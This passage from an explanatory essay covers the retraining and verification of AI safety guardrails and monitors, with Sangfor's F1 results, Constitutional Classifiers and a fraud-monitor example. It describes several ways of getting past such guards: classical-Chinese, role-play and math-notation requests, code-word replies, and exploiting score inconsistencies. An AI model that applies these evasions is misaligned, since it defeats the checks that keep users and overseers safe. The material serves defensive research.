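Retraining on discovered failures can work well without any certificate. Ming and colleagues describe a guardrail that the Chinese company Sangfor has updated this way since April 2026. When people confirm a new kind of failure, language models write about 4,000 related examples, some harmful and some harmless. Other checks remove bad labels, and Sangfor retrains the guardrail from its base model on all the data collected so far. Each round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The table gives F1 scores for six threats.

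| Threat, in order of discovery | Original guardrail | Just before its own round | After its own round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation about physical dangers | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

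The test examples were not in the training data, so the guardrail did more than memorise the counterexamples from each round. The final version also scored between 92 and 97 on separate test sets that reproduce published attacks of three of these types. But repairs for earlier threats raised the score on a later threat by only 3 to 11 points before the round that targeted it. The guardrail therefore remained largely unprepared for each new kind of failure until someone found it and trained the guardrail on it.

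Counterexamples alone made poor training data. For the gambling threat, Ming and colleagues first kept only the new examples that the existing guardrail got wrong or classified with low confidence. The retrained guardrail then blocked 8.8% of the harmless test examples, compared with 1.5% when they also kept some easy ones.

The effect of retraining on false alarms varies between studies. Sangfor's false alarms fell from 17.8% to 1.5% on the gambling test and from 66.9% to 1.7% on the role-play test, probably because each round included harmless examples that resembled the harmful ones. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) reports that retraining a guard on known attacks cut misses on held-out variants from 69.4% to about 1%, while false alarms on harmless look-alikes rose from 0.2% to 0.7%. Anthropic's retrained classifier for Fable 5 also stopped more harmless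 requests.

Sometimes more training data can't fix the failure. Attackers got past the first Constitutional Classifiers by having the model answer in code words, so that a harmful reply looked innocent on its own. As in Ana's and Ben's conversations, a harmful reply and a harmless one can have the same wording. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt.

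Red-teamers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts on the new design. That is about half the old design's rate, though with so few cases the difference could be chance. Refusals on real traffic also fell, from 0.073% to 0.038%, so the extra information did not increase false alarms.

### Where the loop can finish

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no efficient external filter can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The prospects for repair are better when a monitor reads a few numbers with known limits and must satisfy a short list of written rules, because a complete verifier can search every input for counterexamples and the rules supply their labels.

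If a rule concerns a single action, such as a ban on payments above $10,000 to new payees, a gate can enforce it directly, so no network has to learn it. The loop is more useful for rules about how a learned score behaves. Suppose a monitor scores payments for fraud using the amount, the age of the payee's account and the number of earlier payments to it, and the gate blocks payments that score above 0.5. One sensible rule is that raising the amount, with everything else unchanged, never lowers the score. A gate that processes one payment at a time can't check this.

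A solver might find that a payment of $4,000 scores 0.6 and an otherwise identical payment of $4,100 scores 0.4. A thief could then get past the gate by taking the larger amount. Somebody could make either payment, so the counterexample is real. The method of Zavatteri and colleagues would change both scores to 0.5, the nearest values that obey the rule, and the learner would add the corrected examples to its data and train again. The labelled examples of fraud would still determine how well the monitor recognises thieves, while the solver would make sure that thieves could not evade it by increasing the payment.

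Even in a small domain, the designer has to describe the possible inputs carefully. The solver in the robot experiment could set each input to any number in its range, so it could return a room with a child half a metre away and a child count of zero. Repairs based on such impossible cases are wasted, but a designer can exclude these cases with a few more constraints. That is much easier than describing every hidden state that a text can produce.

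A complete verifier also preserves earlier repairs. In the bounded case, the solver checks the old rules along with the new one, and the loop ends only when the network satisfies them all. Sangfor's stopping rule, by contrast, allows a new version of the guardrail to lose up to five F1 points on an earlier threat.
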